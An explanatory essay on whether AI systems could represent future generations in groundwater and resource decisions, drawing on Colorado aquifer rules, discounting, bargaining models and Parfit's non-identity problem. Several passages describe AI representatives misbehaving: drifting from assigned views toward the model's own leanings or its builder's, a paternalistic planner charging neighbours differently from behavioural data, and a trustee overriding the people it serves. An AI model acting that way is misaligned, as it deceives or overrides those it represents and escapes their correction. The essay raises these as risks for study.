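# Could advanced AI represent the preferences of future generations in economic and resource decisions?

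## Why do people not yet born have no say in today's prices?

Many economic decisions partly affect people who do not exist yet. Those who decide how much oil to burn or how much public debt to run up will be dead before some of the consequences arrive, leaving them to people who had no part in the decision. Philosophers call this a problem of intergenerational justice. The usual remedies are laws, taxes and funds that present people run on behalf of later ones. A newer proposal, which several writers have made in different versions, is to have an advanced AI system represent future people, meaning everyone not yet born at the time of a decision, whoever they turn out to be. Such an AI representative might bid or bargain for them, advise officials, or calculate prices that take them into account. Whether any of this would help depends on what future people lack now, most of which can be seen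 in a decision about groundwater in Colorado.

### How fast to pump

The Denver Basin aquifers are layers of water-bearing rock east of Colorado's Front Range. Lytle and Bader (2025), in *Denver Basin Aquifer Resources*, a study for El Paso County, call the supply non-renewable, because very little new water seeps in. A gallon that someone pumps this year is a gallon that nobody can pump later. Colorado fixes the yearly amount with a formula:

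V = (A × b × Sy) / 100

Here A is the area of a property in acres, b is the thickness of the saturated rock in feet, and Sy is the specific yield, the share of the rock's volume that would drain out as water. Their product estimates all the water under the property. The state lets the owner take a hundredth of that amount each year, while El Paso County uses a three-hundredth when it assesses new housing. For 100 acres over 200 feet of saturated rock with a specific yield of 0.15, the estimate is 3,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The state's rule therefore allows 30 acre-feet a year and the county's allows 10.

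The county adopted its rule in November 1986, and opponents challenged it in court, as Judge Van Cise recorded. The rule does burden people living today. A commissioner quoted in Pikes Peak Bulletin's *Runaway development, water supply issues raised at county commissioners meet-and-greet* said it favors larger building lots, which means fewer homes. Lytle and Bader credit the rule with protecting the aquifers, though they think light use is the more likely explanation in the far east and south of the county. El Paso County (2025) presented their findings without recommending any change to the rule.

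In *Parker Water v. Rein* (2024), the Colorado Supreme Court confirmed that the state engineer may cap the total volume a well draws over the life of its permit. A local water district had wanted to keep pumping the yearly maximum indefinitely. The majority tied the cap to preserving water "for current and future generations", according to Estes Valley Voice's *State high court upholds state engineers power to limit groundwater withdrawals* (2024). The court took future generations into account, although they could not be a party to the case.

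### What goes into a price

Officials chose the 100 and the 300. Suppose instead that a landowner put 30 acre-feet up for sale and four buyers wanted 10 each. A brewery would pay up to $1,500 an acre-foot, a housing estate $1,200, a golf course $1,000 and a hay farmer $300. The price would settle somewhere between $300 and $1,000, and the farmer would go without. All four buyers would have affected the result, including the farmer, but someone with a desperate need and no money would not. The philosopher Clark Wolf points out in *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations* (1996) that destitute people are "unwilling" to pay much for bread, and that it would be absurd to conclude they do not need it.

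Prices also omit whatever nobody trades. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is missing from its price. If the brewery's purchase leaves less water for a household in 2126, that household bears a cost that neither the brewery nor the landowner had to consider. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard remedies: quantity limits, taxes and subsidies, and tradable permits. The 300-year rule is a quantity limit. Korinek adds that all these remedies require a political choice about how to value the harm.

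A living neighbor who values the water more than the brewery does can outbid it. The household of 2126 might also offer the landowner enough to wait, and both might gain, but it cannot make the offer because it does not yet exist. Economists call this a missing market, meaning that a trade that would benefit both sides cannot take place.

A planner can try to fill the gap with a shadow price, a calculated price for something that no market prices properly. To calculate it, the planner needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later cost or benefit is marked down to compare it with one today. The marked-down figure is the present value. Economists disagree about what belongs in the rate, partly on ethical grounds. Say the planner expects an acre-foot to be worth $1,000 to the household in 100 years, and discounts at 3% a year. Each year of delay divides the value by 1.03, so the present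 value is 1,000 / 1.03^100, or about $52. Anyone who pumped an acre-foot today would then pay $52 on top of the cost of pumping. At 1% the charge would be $370, and at 5% it would be $7.60. For a household 300 years away, at 3%, the charge is 14 cents, which gives some idea of how far El Paso County's rule departs from ordinary discounting.

### The absent buyers

Future people cannot buy things or sign contracts. A blogger quoted by Econlib concludes that their preferences about how fast to extract a resource therefore do not affect its market price. They also cannot vote to correct the price through politics. People are often considerate toward strangers and foreign governments because these can return a favor or retaliate for an injury, but future people can do neither.

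Robert Solow (1974), in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish version of a lecture on exhaustible resources, said he might accept the outcome of a market in which everyone who will ever live could trade, though he would still want to know who had handed out the property at the start. Such a market is impossible, and in real markets, he observed, only we, their ancestors, represent later generations. Parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, but Solow doubted that this chain of concern could give the right weight to people living a thousand years from now.

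Wolf makes a similar point with a two-person economy. Adam and Eve trade food for firewood until neither can gain unless the other loses, which economists call Pareto optimal. They could also work their land harder, live better for ninety years, and leave it nearly barren afterward. Every year's trade could still be Pareto optimal as the land declined. Love for their children might not stop them, since the children and grandchildren would enjoy the good years too.

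### The owner who waits

Defenders of markets have a good answer to much of this. Future people do not need to bid, they argue, because somebody alive today can make money by bidding for them. Joseph Martino, a technology forecaster, made this case in Reason's *Inheriting the Earth*. If a resource will be worth more later, its owner gains by keeping it. An owner who will be dead by then can still sell it at a price based on what buyers expect it to earn. Similarly, savings banks can make 30-year mortgages with the money of depositors who may not live 30 years, because other banks will buy the mortgages. A speculator who stores a resource, even purely for profit, forces present users to outbid the people who will want it later.

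In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how prices would move if owners behaved like this. Solow derives the result from the owner's choice. An owner who leaves water in the ground earns nothing from it unless its price rises. The owner does better to pump the water, sell it and bank the proceeds if the price rises more slowly than money grows in the bank, and to wait if it rises faster. Owners are content to sell some and keep some only when the two rates match. Hotelling's rule is therefore that, in the simplest case, the price of an exhaustible resource, net of extraction costs, rises at the rate of interest.

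Suppose the net price is $1,000 an acre-foot today and the interest rate is 3%. Under the rule, the net price rises to $1,030 next year, about $2,030 in 24 years and about $19,200 in a century. Each of those sums has a present value of $1,000, so the landowner does equally well selling the water in any year. If owners expect only $1,010 next year, they rush to sell, and the extra supply pushes today's price down to about $981, at which point waiting pays 3% again. If they expect $1,060, they hold water back until today's price reaches about $1,029. News of future scarcity therefore raises today's price and leads present users to cut back, without any input from future people.

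Hotelling even worried that owners might conserve too much. A monopolist generally sells slowly to keep prices high, and Solow remarks that this helps conservationists.

### Where the reply fails

First, the resource needs an owner. Hotelling made an exception, Solow notes, for underground pools that several owners can tap, because whatever one leaves another can take. The High Plains aquifer, which lies under eight states, is a large but imperfect example, since rain partly refills it. Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase* puts the average fall in Kansas at 0.57 feet a year from 1996 to 2025, though levels rose by 0.2 feet in 2025. Kansas Geological Survey's *KGS Report Assesses Health of the High Plains Aquifer* reports that less than 40% of the original thickness remains in some areas, and that pumping 18% to 32% less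 would hold levels steady in most of the threatened areas for at least one to two decades. A farmer who made that cut alone would bear its whole cost and share the benefit with every neighbor. Colorado's formula avoids some of this problem by giving each landowner a fixed volume, which a neighbor's pumping does not reduce on paper.

The owner must also expect to remain the owner. Solow credits the economist William Vickrey with observing that insecure ownership matters especially for natural resources. Someone who sees a 3% chance each year of losing a deposit needs its price to rise by about 6% a year, instead of 3%, to gain by waiting. Martino's own main example is helium, which private firms did not store even though storing it looked profitable. He blames the US government, because officials could sell its large stockpile at any moment. He may well be right, but that would mean the possibility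 of a political decision was enough to stop private conservation.

Wolf's best-known worry is that owners die and so care less about gains they will not live to enjoy, while company managers often have to show results quickly. This is a weaker objection to Martino than it looks, since an elderly owner can sell to a younger one. But the worry still applies when the benefit depends on a long series of owners. If each owner holds the water for 20 years, a century takes five owners, and each must trust that the next will pay for a benefit still further off. No futures markets (markets in promises to deliver later) reach that far, and Solow thought resource markets vulnerable to surprises. Martino concedes that forecasts fail. In the 1920s people expected a great demand for helium in airships, and anyone who stored it for that purpose would have lost money.

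Even if owners are secure and forecast well, they will forecast what later buyers can pay, which may differ from what those buyers need. Wolf argues that owners who expect a poorer future should sell early, before prices fall. He objects that Hotelling's model assumes continued prosperity, which its admirers want it to prove. How much this matters depends on the century. Solow points out that past generations were far poorer than their descendants and could perhaps have saved less.

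The interest rate is the harder problem. A rush to sell a resource lowers today's price until waiting pays again, so Wolf goes too far in saying that an owner should sell all of it at once when it gains value more slowly than money does. But the rate still determines how the stock is divided between present and later users. In a simple example, two groups, one now and one later, share 100 units of water that cost nothing to pump. Each group would use 100 units if water were free, and one unit less for every dollar added to the price. Owners know all this and follow Hotelling's rule exactly.

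| Interest rate | Units used now / later, groups 25 years apart | Units used now / later, groups 100 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 1% | 56 / 44 | 73 / 27 |
| 3% | 68 / 32 | 95 / 5 |
| 5% | 77 / 23 | 99 / 1 |

Although the groups are equally large, rich and thirsty, and every owner's rights are secure, the group a century away gets 5 units at an interest rate of 3%. Present people set that rate through their own saving and borrowing. Solow gives reasons to think it is higher than a society would choose on reflection, in which case the resource runs out too soon. Private investors demand higher returns to make up for taxes and for risks that society as a whole does not face.

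This need not be unfair. Money invested at 3% grows nineteenfold in a century, so if the first group invested what it earned from the water and left it all to the second, the second might prefer the money to the water. But the second group gets the money only if the first leaves it to them. Solow thought that the distribution between generations depends on what each one bequeaths, and that choosing a discount rate for society is in effect a policy decision about that distribution. Money is also a poor replacement for something that has no substitute. Solow took the limited evidence of his time to show that other inputs could often replace exhaustible resources. Wolf grants that scarcity encourages invention, but finds it easier to imagine a substitute for copper than for clean air. A Colorado town that runs out of groundwater might pay to pipe in river water.

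### Preferences and interests

The preferences of the residents of 2126 are what they would choose among the available options, such as whether they would give up a full aquifer for a pipeline and a richer town. Their interests are what would make their lives go better, whether or not they would choose it. One person's preferences and interests can differ. A homeowner may want cheap water for a lawn but be better off with a reserve for dry years. Markets respond to preferences, and only to those that people can back with money.

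Wolf's own standard concerns the interests of later people. He says that if we can meet present needs without leaving later people unable to meet theirs, we must prefer that to a course that tends toward depletion. Martino asks instead about later people's preferences. He wonders whether they would rather have land unspoiled by toxic waste or the richer economy that cheap disposal made possible, and says that nobody can know. He therefore uses relative costs as society's best estimate, although those costs depend on what living people will pay.

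It takes very little knowledge of the residents of 2126 to say that they will need drinking water, so a representative of their interests could argue for the aquifer's 300-year rule largely from hydrology and the cost of other supplies. A representative of their preferences would have to know whether they would rather have the water or the houses, roads and savings that faster pumping would have paid for.

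## What would an AI representative of future people do?

Suppose El Paso County wanted an AI system to give the household of 2126 some influence on this year's groundwater pumping. Even if the system could act or speak for that household, the county would have to decide what role to give it. The county could give the AI money to buy water, let it set the charge for pumping, make landowners bargain with it, or give it a seat at the commissioners' meetings. These roles would give the AI very different amounts of power and leave different amounts of water in the ground.

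### Buying water

*Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) distinguishes two economic roles for AI. A market participant buys, sells or contributes under existing rules, while a market maker designs the rules. Researchers usually assume that an AI participant maximizes its own payoff, so its designers would have to include concern for future generations in its objective.

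In the Colorado example, such an AI would be a fifth bidder for the landowner's 30 acre-feet, which would otherwise go to the brewery, the housing estate and the golf course. If it offered $1,100 an acre-foot for 10 acre-feet, it would outbid the golf course and could leave its share in the ground. But if it discounted at 3% a year, it would bid only $52, the present value of the household's $1,000, and lose even to the hay farmer. At 1% it would bid $370 and still get nothing, because the three higher bidders would take all the water. To justify $1,100 at 3%, it would have to expect the household to value an acre-foot at about $21,000, and a speculator with the same forecast would already be buying. The AI would therefore save water that speculators wouldn't mainly when it discounts less than investors do.

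Sellers could also take advantage of the AI. Hauser warns that an agent with altruistic goals is vulnerable to people and machines that do not share them. A landowner who never meant to pump could threaten to do so to get the AI to buy from them, and owners elsewhere in the county who now pump lightly could sell the golf course water to replace what it had lost. Hauser doubts that AI participants alone will change much, partly because in laboratory games they have not raised cooperation far above what people achieve among themselves.

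### Setting the rules

Hauser has higher hopes for AI as a market maker, which economists also call a social planner. The AI would try rules, watch how people respond, and then adjust the rules. Its objective could include outcomes across many generations. A market maker could revise El Paso County's 300-year figure whenever monitoring wells showed water levels falling faster or slower than expected, or replace it with a charge on each acre-foot of water. Such a charge would be a shadow price, though Hauser writes only of changing prices.

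The discount rate matters just as much here. Leaving pumping costs aside, a charge of $52 would cut into the landowner's profit without stopping any of the three sales. The golf course would drop out only when the charge passed $1,000. But the market maker has two advantages over the bidder. It needs no money of its own, and its charge would apply to every well in the county, so the golf course could not avoid it by going to a neighbor.

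Rules that make people cooperate often rely on reciprocity, and Hauser concedes that without it the planner loses one of its strongest tools. As substitutes, he suggests that the AI could run a central system of punishments and could also manage an institution that links generations whose lives partly overlap, so that each does something for the next and receives something back. For example, older residents of the county might pump less while younger ones paid more toward their care. Such a chain could in principle last until 2126, but every generation until then would have to maintain it.

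More troublingly, Hauser also suggests that the AI could use administrative or behavioral data to predict how willing people are to cooperate with future generations, and then treat them differently. Two neighbors with identical wells might face different charges because the system predicted that one was more willing to cooperate. Hauser himself asks where the role of a paternalistic AI planner should end.

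### Bargaining over the aquifer

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbors could reach a deal that suited both, without a regulator. Transaction costs (the effort of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them) usually prevent this. Most economists think the idea is useless between generations, since one side is absent. Howard (2011), in *The Value and Applicability of Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting*, replied that an existing body, such as a government agency or an environmental group, could bargain on behalf of future generations. Howard was writing about human representatives, but an AI could also fill this role.

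Howard's model has two generations. The first divides its labor between extracting a resource and making goods with it. Using the resource causes pollution, which harms the second generation, while any research the first generation pays for makes the second more productive. Left to itself, the first generation ignores the pollution and does no research. Howard therefore gives the second generation ownership of the resource. The first makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, consisting of the amount of the resource it wants to use, r, and the amount of research it will do in return, A. The representative accepts if the second generation ends up at least as well off as it would be with no deal, which requires

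A ≥ γT × (e^(φr^(1+θ)) − 1) / ρ

Here T is the first generation's productivity, γ is the factor by which productivity would grow anyway, and ρ is the gain from each unit of research. φ and θ determine how quickly the harm from pollution increases. With Howard's baseline values (T = 1, γ = 1.4, ρ = 1.3, and φ and θ both 0.2), using 1 unit of the resource requires 0.24 units of research. Using 1.75 units, the amount the first generation would use if left alone, requires 0.52. Because the required research rises so steeply, the first generation does best to use about 1.16 units and devote about 11% of its output to research.

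For most of the parameter values Howard tried, bargaining produced much more total welfare than no policy, and slightly less than a resource tax that funded research. Bargaining's weakness is that, in this form of negotiation, the first generation offers just enough to win consent. It therefore keeps all the gains from the deal, and the second generation is exactly as well off as if nobody had touched the resource. When research becomes more productive, Howard's bargainers do less of it, because a smaller amount now wins consent, whereas an ideal planner would do more. A representative that could make counteroffers might do better, and Howard suggests adding richer negotiation to the model.

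The model also assumes that the resource is plentiful, so pollution is the only harm to later people. In the Denver Basin, later people would lose the water itself, and an offer would have to compensate them for that too, as Howard notes for scarce resources generally. The AI would hold the rights to the water under the 100 acres, and anyone who wanted 30 acre-feet would have to offer something in exchange, such as a share of a pipeline or a plant to recycle wastewater. Howard sketches a similar procedure for fossil fuel under public land. Companies would bid with money, research or emissions cuts elsewhere, and the government would take the bid that was best for future people, or none if they would gain more from leaving the fuel in the ground.

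This would change the aquifer decision more than a fifth bidder or a modest charge would, because nobody could pump until someone made an acceptable offer. It would also take away a right that Colorado landowners now have.

Critics object that nobody knows what future people will want. Howard answers that an official who sets a tax to benefit them also has to guess what they will want. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a tax, but it works less well against someone who prefers a fixed limit like the 300-year rule, which depends much less on such guesses.

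In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent. The agent learns its user's preferences through conversation and negotiates with millions of other agents at almost no cost. A parent whose child has asthma might have an agent that charges diesel trucks for using their street, and a truck's agent would then pay or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately band together and name one price.

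Krier never mentions future generations, and all of these agents serve living people. They could still help conserve an aquifer such as the one under the High Plains. A farmer there who cuts back alone mostly saves water for the neighbors, but agents could arrange for all the farmers to cut back together. The farmers would do this for their own later years, however, and nobody in the negotiation would represent the people living there in 2126.

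Two of Krier's ideas would make it easier to add such a party. He wants public money to pay for the agents of people who cannot afford them, much as it pays for public defenders, and he treats who starts with which rights as a collective political choice. A legislature could therefore fund an agent for future people and give them rights to bargain with. Krier's main safeguard, that users will abandon an agent that serves them badly, does not carry over, because the household of 2126 cannot change providers. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, likewise describes agents "continuously aligning to our preferences", which requires somebody whose preferences they can keep checking.

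### Speaking at the meeting

Commissioners, legislators and judges made most of the decisions about the Denver Basin, so an AI might have more influence by talking to them. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) uses the term "AI Voice" for the words, pictures and other output an AI system can use to represent those who cannot speak for themselves, including future generations and the natural environment. The paper distinguishes the right to speak from the right to decide, which gives four possible roles.

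| Role | May it speak? | May it decide? | What it could do about the aquifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserve time on the commissioners' agenda for effects after 2100 |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Model water levels under the 100-year and 300-year rules and recommend one |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divide a fixed yearly volume among applicants, using criteria that the commissioners chose |
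| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argue for a rule and then vote on it |

The optimizer is close to Hauser's market maker, except that people choose its criteria. The consultant would be the easiest to introduce because the commissioners could ignore its advice, but for the same reason it might change nothing. Scheuermann and Aristidou see promise in the two roles with decision rights but think these roles raise hard questions about moral and legal responsibility. They want experts in the subject to check what the AI produces and help decide which rights it gets, because a system can imitate how people talk without understanding the experience behind it.

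An AI may also fail to keep to the views it is assigned to represent. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the underlying model's own leanings as they debated. A system that spoke for the household of 2126 might drift in the same way, and the drift would be hard to notice because nobody knows what that household would say. An AI representing living people can at least start from their views, as each agent does on *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users.

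AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, is mostly about AI proxies for voters, but it suggests that proxies could also represent children, animals and future generations while legislators draft and debate laws. These proxies would not have a vote. If Colorado's legislators considered replacing the state's 100-year allowance with a 300-year one, a proxy for future generations could propose wording, estimate the effects and object to exemptions. The essay recommends that a voter's proxy guess the voter's opinion on a new question and then ask whether the guess was right. Future people can't be asked, so it would be harder to notice if their proxy were biased toward the views of the company that built it, a fault the essay also warns about.

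### What the job consists of

An agent that shops for a living person needs three qualities, according to Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*. It must be capable, know the preferences of its principal (the person or body on whose behalf it acts) and act on them faithfully. A representative of future people has more to do. Its work comes down to five tasks:

1. Identify the people it represents.
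2. Predict what they will want.
3. Weigh their wants against those of people alive now.
4. Obtain the means to act, such as money, legal rights or a hearing.
5. Act faithfully on their behalf.

The shopping agent can skip much of this because its principal is already identified, it spends that principal's money, and sellers can look after themselves. For the aquifer, even the first task, identifying the principal, takes some thought. The AI might represent whoever lives above the aquifer in 2126, or everyone who will live there over the next 300 years, including descendants of people who have not yet moved to Colorado.

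Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent can misjudge what its principal wants either because the principal can't say exactly what they want or because the agent misunderstands what they say. They expect better AI to reduce the misunderstandings, though the principal's vagueness may remain. Future people can't tell an agent what they want, so a better model helps only to the extent that it can predict their wants from other evidence, such as how people today cope with dry wells.

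The versions of the proposal rely on these tasks to different degrees. The bidder has to weigh what future people want against what present people want each time it names a price. Howard's representative avoids most of that because it only has to judge whether a deal leaves later people worse off than no deal, but somebody must first have given those people the resource. A consultant needs no money or property, but it needs commissioners who will listen. A market maker needs legal authority over other people's wells. All of them depend on the fifth task, which is a matter of alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues the goals it is meant to pursue.

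What counts as acting faithfully depends on whether the AI is a delegate or a trustee, an old distinction in political theory. A delegate does what the people it represents would choose, and a trustee does what it judges best for them. Suppose most residents of 2126 would gladly accept a half-empty aquifer in return for a richer town, but a long drought would then leave them short of water. A delegate that predicted their choice correctly would allow the pumping, while a trustee might refuse.

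Krier's agents are mostly delegates, though he leaves open whether they should correct their users' psychological biases or reproduce them. Howard wants a representative that estimates future preferences accurately and is committed to the future's best interests, but does not discuss what it should do when the two conflict. Hauser considers basing the AI's objective on surveys of how people value the future, but the answers would come from living people rather than future ones, and they vary between cultures. He also considers an AI that pursues humanity's long-term interests whatever people today prefer, which would be a trustee. He adds that its objective might give weight to a diverse ecosystem as well as to human survival, in which case it would no longer serve only people.

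An AI trustee, which would serve future people's needs, has less to predict than a delegate, which would act on their preferences, because needs change more slowly than tastes. But a trustee requires more trust, because it can always maintain that people in 2126 are mistaken about their own good. If a delegate forecast their preferences wrongly, they could at least recognize the error.

### Relying on markets and democracy

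Future people may not need a special representative. In August 2026, Goldstein and Salib argued in *Liberalism Forever* that markets under democratic government, suitably adapted, are the best way to manage even the far future. They expect AI to lower transaction costs, so that people can bargain away more externalities, and to make the rest easier to measure and tax.

Skeptics of AI planners, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argue that much economic knowledge is tacit, and that some of it may not exist until people face actual prices and choose. They also cite a standard theorem that where markets have no failures, no planner can make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Neither argument settles the aquifer case. The residents of 2126 have made no choices yet, so markets hold no more information about their tastes than an AI would, and the theorem does not apply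 when one group of buyers is missing from the market.

Goldstein and Salib recognize the second problem. They count discounting as a market failure, because today's buyers and sellers usually do not care about people in the distant future. Part of their answer is that agents may live far longer, and someone who expects to be alive in a thousand years has a selfish reason to keep the world in good order.

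For the aquifer, this is an improvement, because an owner who expected to live for 300 years would not have to rely on a series of later buyers to pay for conserving the water. However, Goldstein and Salib concede that selfish, long-lived agents would prefer investments whose gains they can keep, and that such investments "help only themselves in the far future, not the unborn". Conserved groundwater is such an investment, because a gallon used by one household is unavailable to any other. The owner would save it to use or sell, and a child born in 2126 would have to buy it in competition with people who had been building up wealth for a century.

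Goldstein and Salib reply that long-lived agents also have reason to pay for new technology, which benefits everyone once it exists. A cheaper way to purify wastewater would help the child of 2126 whatever its inventors intended. They say only that such investment would "potentially" increase. Long-lived agents would therefore help future people much more where technology can replace what the present uses up than where it cannot. In any case, the owners deciding how much to pump this year do not expect to live for centuries.

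Their argument also leaves room for some kinds of AI representative. They discuss an AI that would reflect at length on what is valuable, and they would let it propose policies and defend them in public but give it no special power. The consultant and the legislative proxy fit that description. The roles their view counts against are the market maker with its own authority and the collaborator with a vote.

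There is a strong argument against giving every AI system a vote. AI systems are cheap to produce and easy to shape, so whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. One suggestion is that an AI built to follow a particular person's instructions might have no vote, because its vote would duplicate that person's. That reason doesn't apply to an AI representing future people, since they have no votes, but its vote would still reflect the choices of whoever designed it.

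### The electricity it would use

Hauser raises an objection to his own proposal: "The more AI we use today, the greater the costs to future generations". AI needs energy, and each generation might use more and more of it, both for its own benefit and to search for solutions for later generations, without finding any. The search would then use up resources and worsen the climate problem it was supposed to solve.

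According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand, and will use about 950 in 2030, or about 3%. Data centers that specialize in AI account for only part of this, but Enlit reports that their demand rose by 50% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose by 3%. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, so the growth comes from people using AI far more, and for tasks that use more energy.

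How much this counts against an AI representative depends on which version a government adopts. A consultant that modeled the Denver Basin once a year would add almost nothing to these totals. Krier's billions of agents, negotiating all day over noise, traffic and parking, could add a great deal, and future people would bear part of the burden without an agent of their own.

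## Who is represented when our choices decide who is born?

El Paso County's 300-year rule leads to fewer homes than the state's 100-year rule would, so it also affects who moves to the county, who meets whom there, and when they have children. By 2126, the household that depends on the aquifer will consist of different people under one rule than under the other. An AI representative that advised on the rule would therefore help determine which people exist for it to represent. Philosophers have argued about this puzzle, called the non-identity problem, since around 1980.

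### Parfit's argument

The best-known version comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a community that can either conserve certain resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more, though still worth living. Most people who consider the case think there is some objection to depletion. Five premises seem to show that there is none:

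1. Each person comes from a particular conception. If your parents had conceived a child a month later instead, that child would have been somebody else, and you would never have existed.
2. A policy that changes how people live also changes when they have children, and with whom.
3. These changes spread, so that after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.
4. Someone whose life is worth living is not worse off than if they had never existed.
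5. A choice is bad only if it is bad for somebody.

The claim about conception does not depend on any contested theory of identity. Some philosophers think that you could in principle have grown from different cells, but they agree that you would not have. Small changes can also affect who is born. Parfit noted in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that when British television closed down an hour early during a miners' strike in 1974, this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchanges may have led to more than a million babies.

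Some choices harm future people in the ordinary way. In Parfit's example, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and it leaks two centuries later. The same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so the leak makes them worse off. The problem arises with large policies, which can change who is born, and it grows with distance in time. A baby due in El Paso County next month will exist whatever the county commissioners decide this week.

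Parfit accepts the first four premises and rejects the last. To support this, he imagines a government that can afford only one of two medical programs. The first would test pregnant women and treat a condition that otherwise disables the child. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with a different, untreatable condition to wait two months until it passes. Either program would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Canceling the first would be worse for the children doctors could have cured, but canceling the second would be worse for no child, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit thinks the programs are equally worthwhile, since the disabled children would be just as badly off in either case. He calls this the No-Difference View and says that more people he knows accept it than reject it, though this is weak evidence for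 it.

A few philosophers keep the last premise and accept that depletion wrongs nobody. David Boonin argues that our objection is a habit carried over from ordinary cases, in which a low quality of life usually means someone has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reasonably replies that people who understand the distinction still think depletion is wrong.

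### A representative without fixed clients

If Parfit is right, depletion has no victims for an AI to represent. In a note to his essay on energy policy, he lists political representation among the relations that hold only between particular people, and says his remarks do not apply to it. His remarks concern our general duties to benefit people and not to harm them.

Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, describes representatives of future people who have to vote on resource depletion. Each policy would bring different people into existence, so the representatives speak for the interests of those they represent whichever way they vote. An AI in this position could hardly betray the people it represents, even by backing depletion, because the people who resulted would not otherwise have existed.

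Better predictions would not solve this. Suppose the AI could interview everyone who would live under each policy. Parfit expects that people who were glad to be alive would not regret the choice that led to their existence, though he allows that some might react differently. People would then tend to endorse whichever policy, depletion or conservation, led to their existence. A delegate is supposed to do what its clients would choose, but it would have opposite instructions from two groups, only one of which will ever exist. Present choices also shape what later people want, but the conflict would remain even if everyone had the same tastes.

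### Eight billion people or twelve billion

Policies usually change how many people are born as well as who they are. Suppose an AI that can forecast perfectly is advising the whole world. Conservation would lead to 8 billion people in some later century, each with a welfare of 90. Depletion would lead to a different 12 billion people, each with a welfare of 70. Zero is the point below which a life is not worth living, so all these lives are well worth living. Three common views in population ethics imply different advice.

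| View | Conservation | Depletion | What the AI should advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's welfare | 8 × 90 = 720 | 12 × 70 = 840 | Deplete |
| Average: divide the sum by the number of people | 90 | 70 | Conserve |
| Person-affecting: an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone in it | Worse for nobody | Worse for nobody | No objection to either |

An AI that followed the person-affecting view would leave the decision to people alive today, who might well prefer to deplete.

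The total and average views disagree here only because the two policies lead to different population sizes. If both policies led to 8 billion people, the totals would be 720 and 560 and the averages 90 and 70, so both views would favor conservation. Parfit states a separate principle that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Principles like this are called impersonal because they compare outcomes regardless of whether any particular person loses.

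With 12 billion people, depletion replaces 8 billion people at 90 with 8 billion at 70, a loss of 160. It also adds another 4 billion people at 70, a gain of 280 on the total view. The AI should therefore recommend conservation if it gives those additional lives less than about 57% of their full value.

Every familiar way of counting people whose existence depends on our choices has problems. On the total view, 800 billion people with a welfare of 1 would be better than 8 billion at 90, because total welfare would be 800 billion rather than 720 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, although some philosophers deny that it is repugnant or argue that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. On the average view, it would be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were happier still. The average view also implies that if everyone alive were in agony,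 adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

A compromise is to count only the amount by which each life exceeds some critical level. At a critical level of 30, the 4 billion additional people contribute 4 × 40 = 160, which exactly offsets the loss, so the policies tie. At any higher level, the AI should recommend conservation. But at a level of 40, the AI would also prefer adding 100 million people at minus 10, whose lives are worse than nothing, to adding a billion people at 30, because the first option counts as a loss of 5 and the second as a loss of 10.

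Parfit later suggested that an outcome can be better in two ways, either because people together benefit more or because each person benefits more. In this example, depletion is better in the first way and conservation in the second. This seems to explain why the case is hard, but an AI would need a rule for weighing the two to act on it.

An AI that followed an impersonal principle could object to depleting resources when the same number of people would exist either way, as most people think it should. However, it would be ranking possible worlds rather than representing anyone. Its designers would have to choose the principle themselves, because they could not ask future people without first deciding which ones to ask.

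### Representing whoever lives there

Perhaps the AI could represent a role. "The residents of 2126" refers to whoever lives in the county that year, much as "the next governor" refers to whoever wins the election. It makes sense to say that the residents of 2126 will have more groundwater under the 300-year rule, even though different people would live there without it. Howard's bargaining model already relies on treating the second generation as a role, since any deal would change who belongs to it.

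Dennis (2014) applies the idea to resources in *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*. Dennis argues that nobody made the oil or the water and nobody deserves more of it for being born first, so each generation, whoever belongs to it, is entitled to an inheritance as useful as ours. On this view, people who use up a resource should pay a tax that funds repairs or compensation, such as research and infrastructure, and each generation must pass the whole inheritance on. An AI that adopted this view could object to depletion without claiming that any particular person would have been better off.

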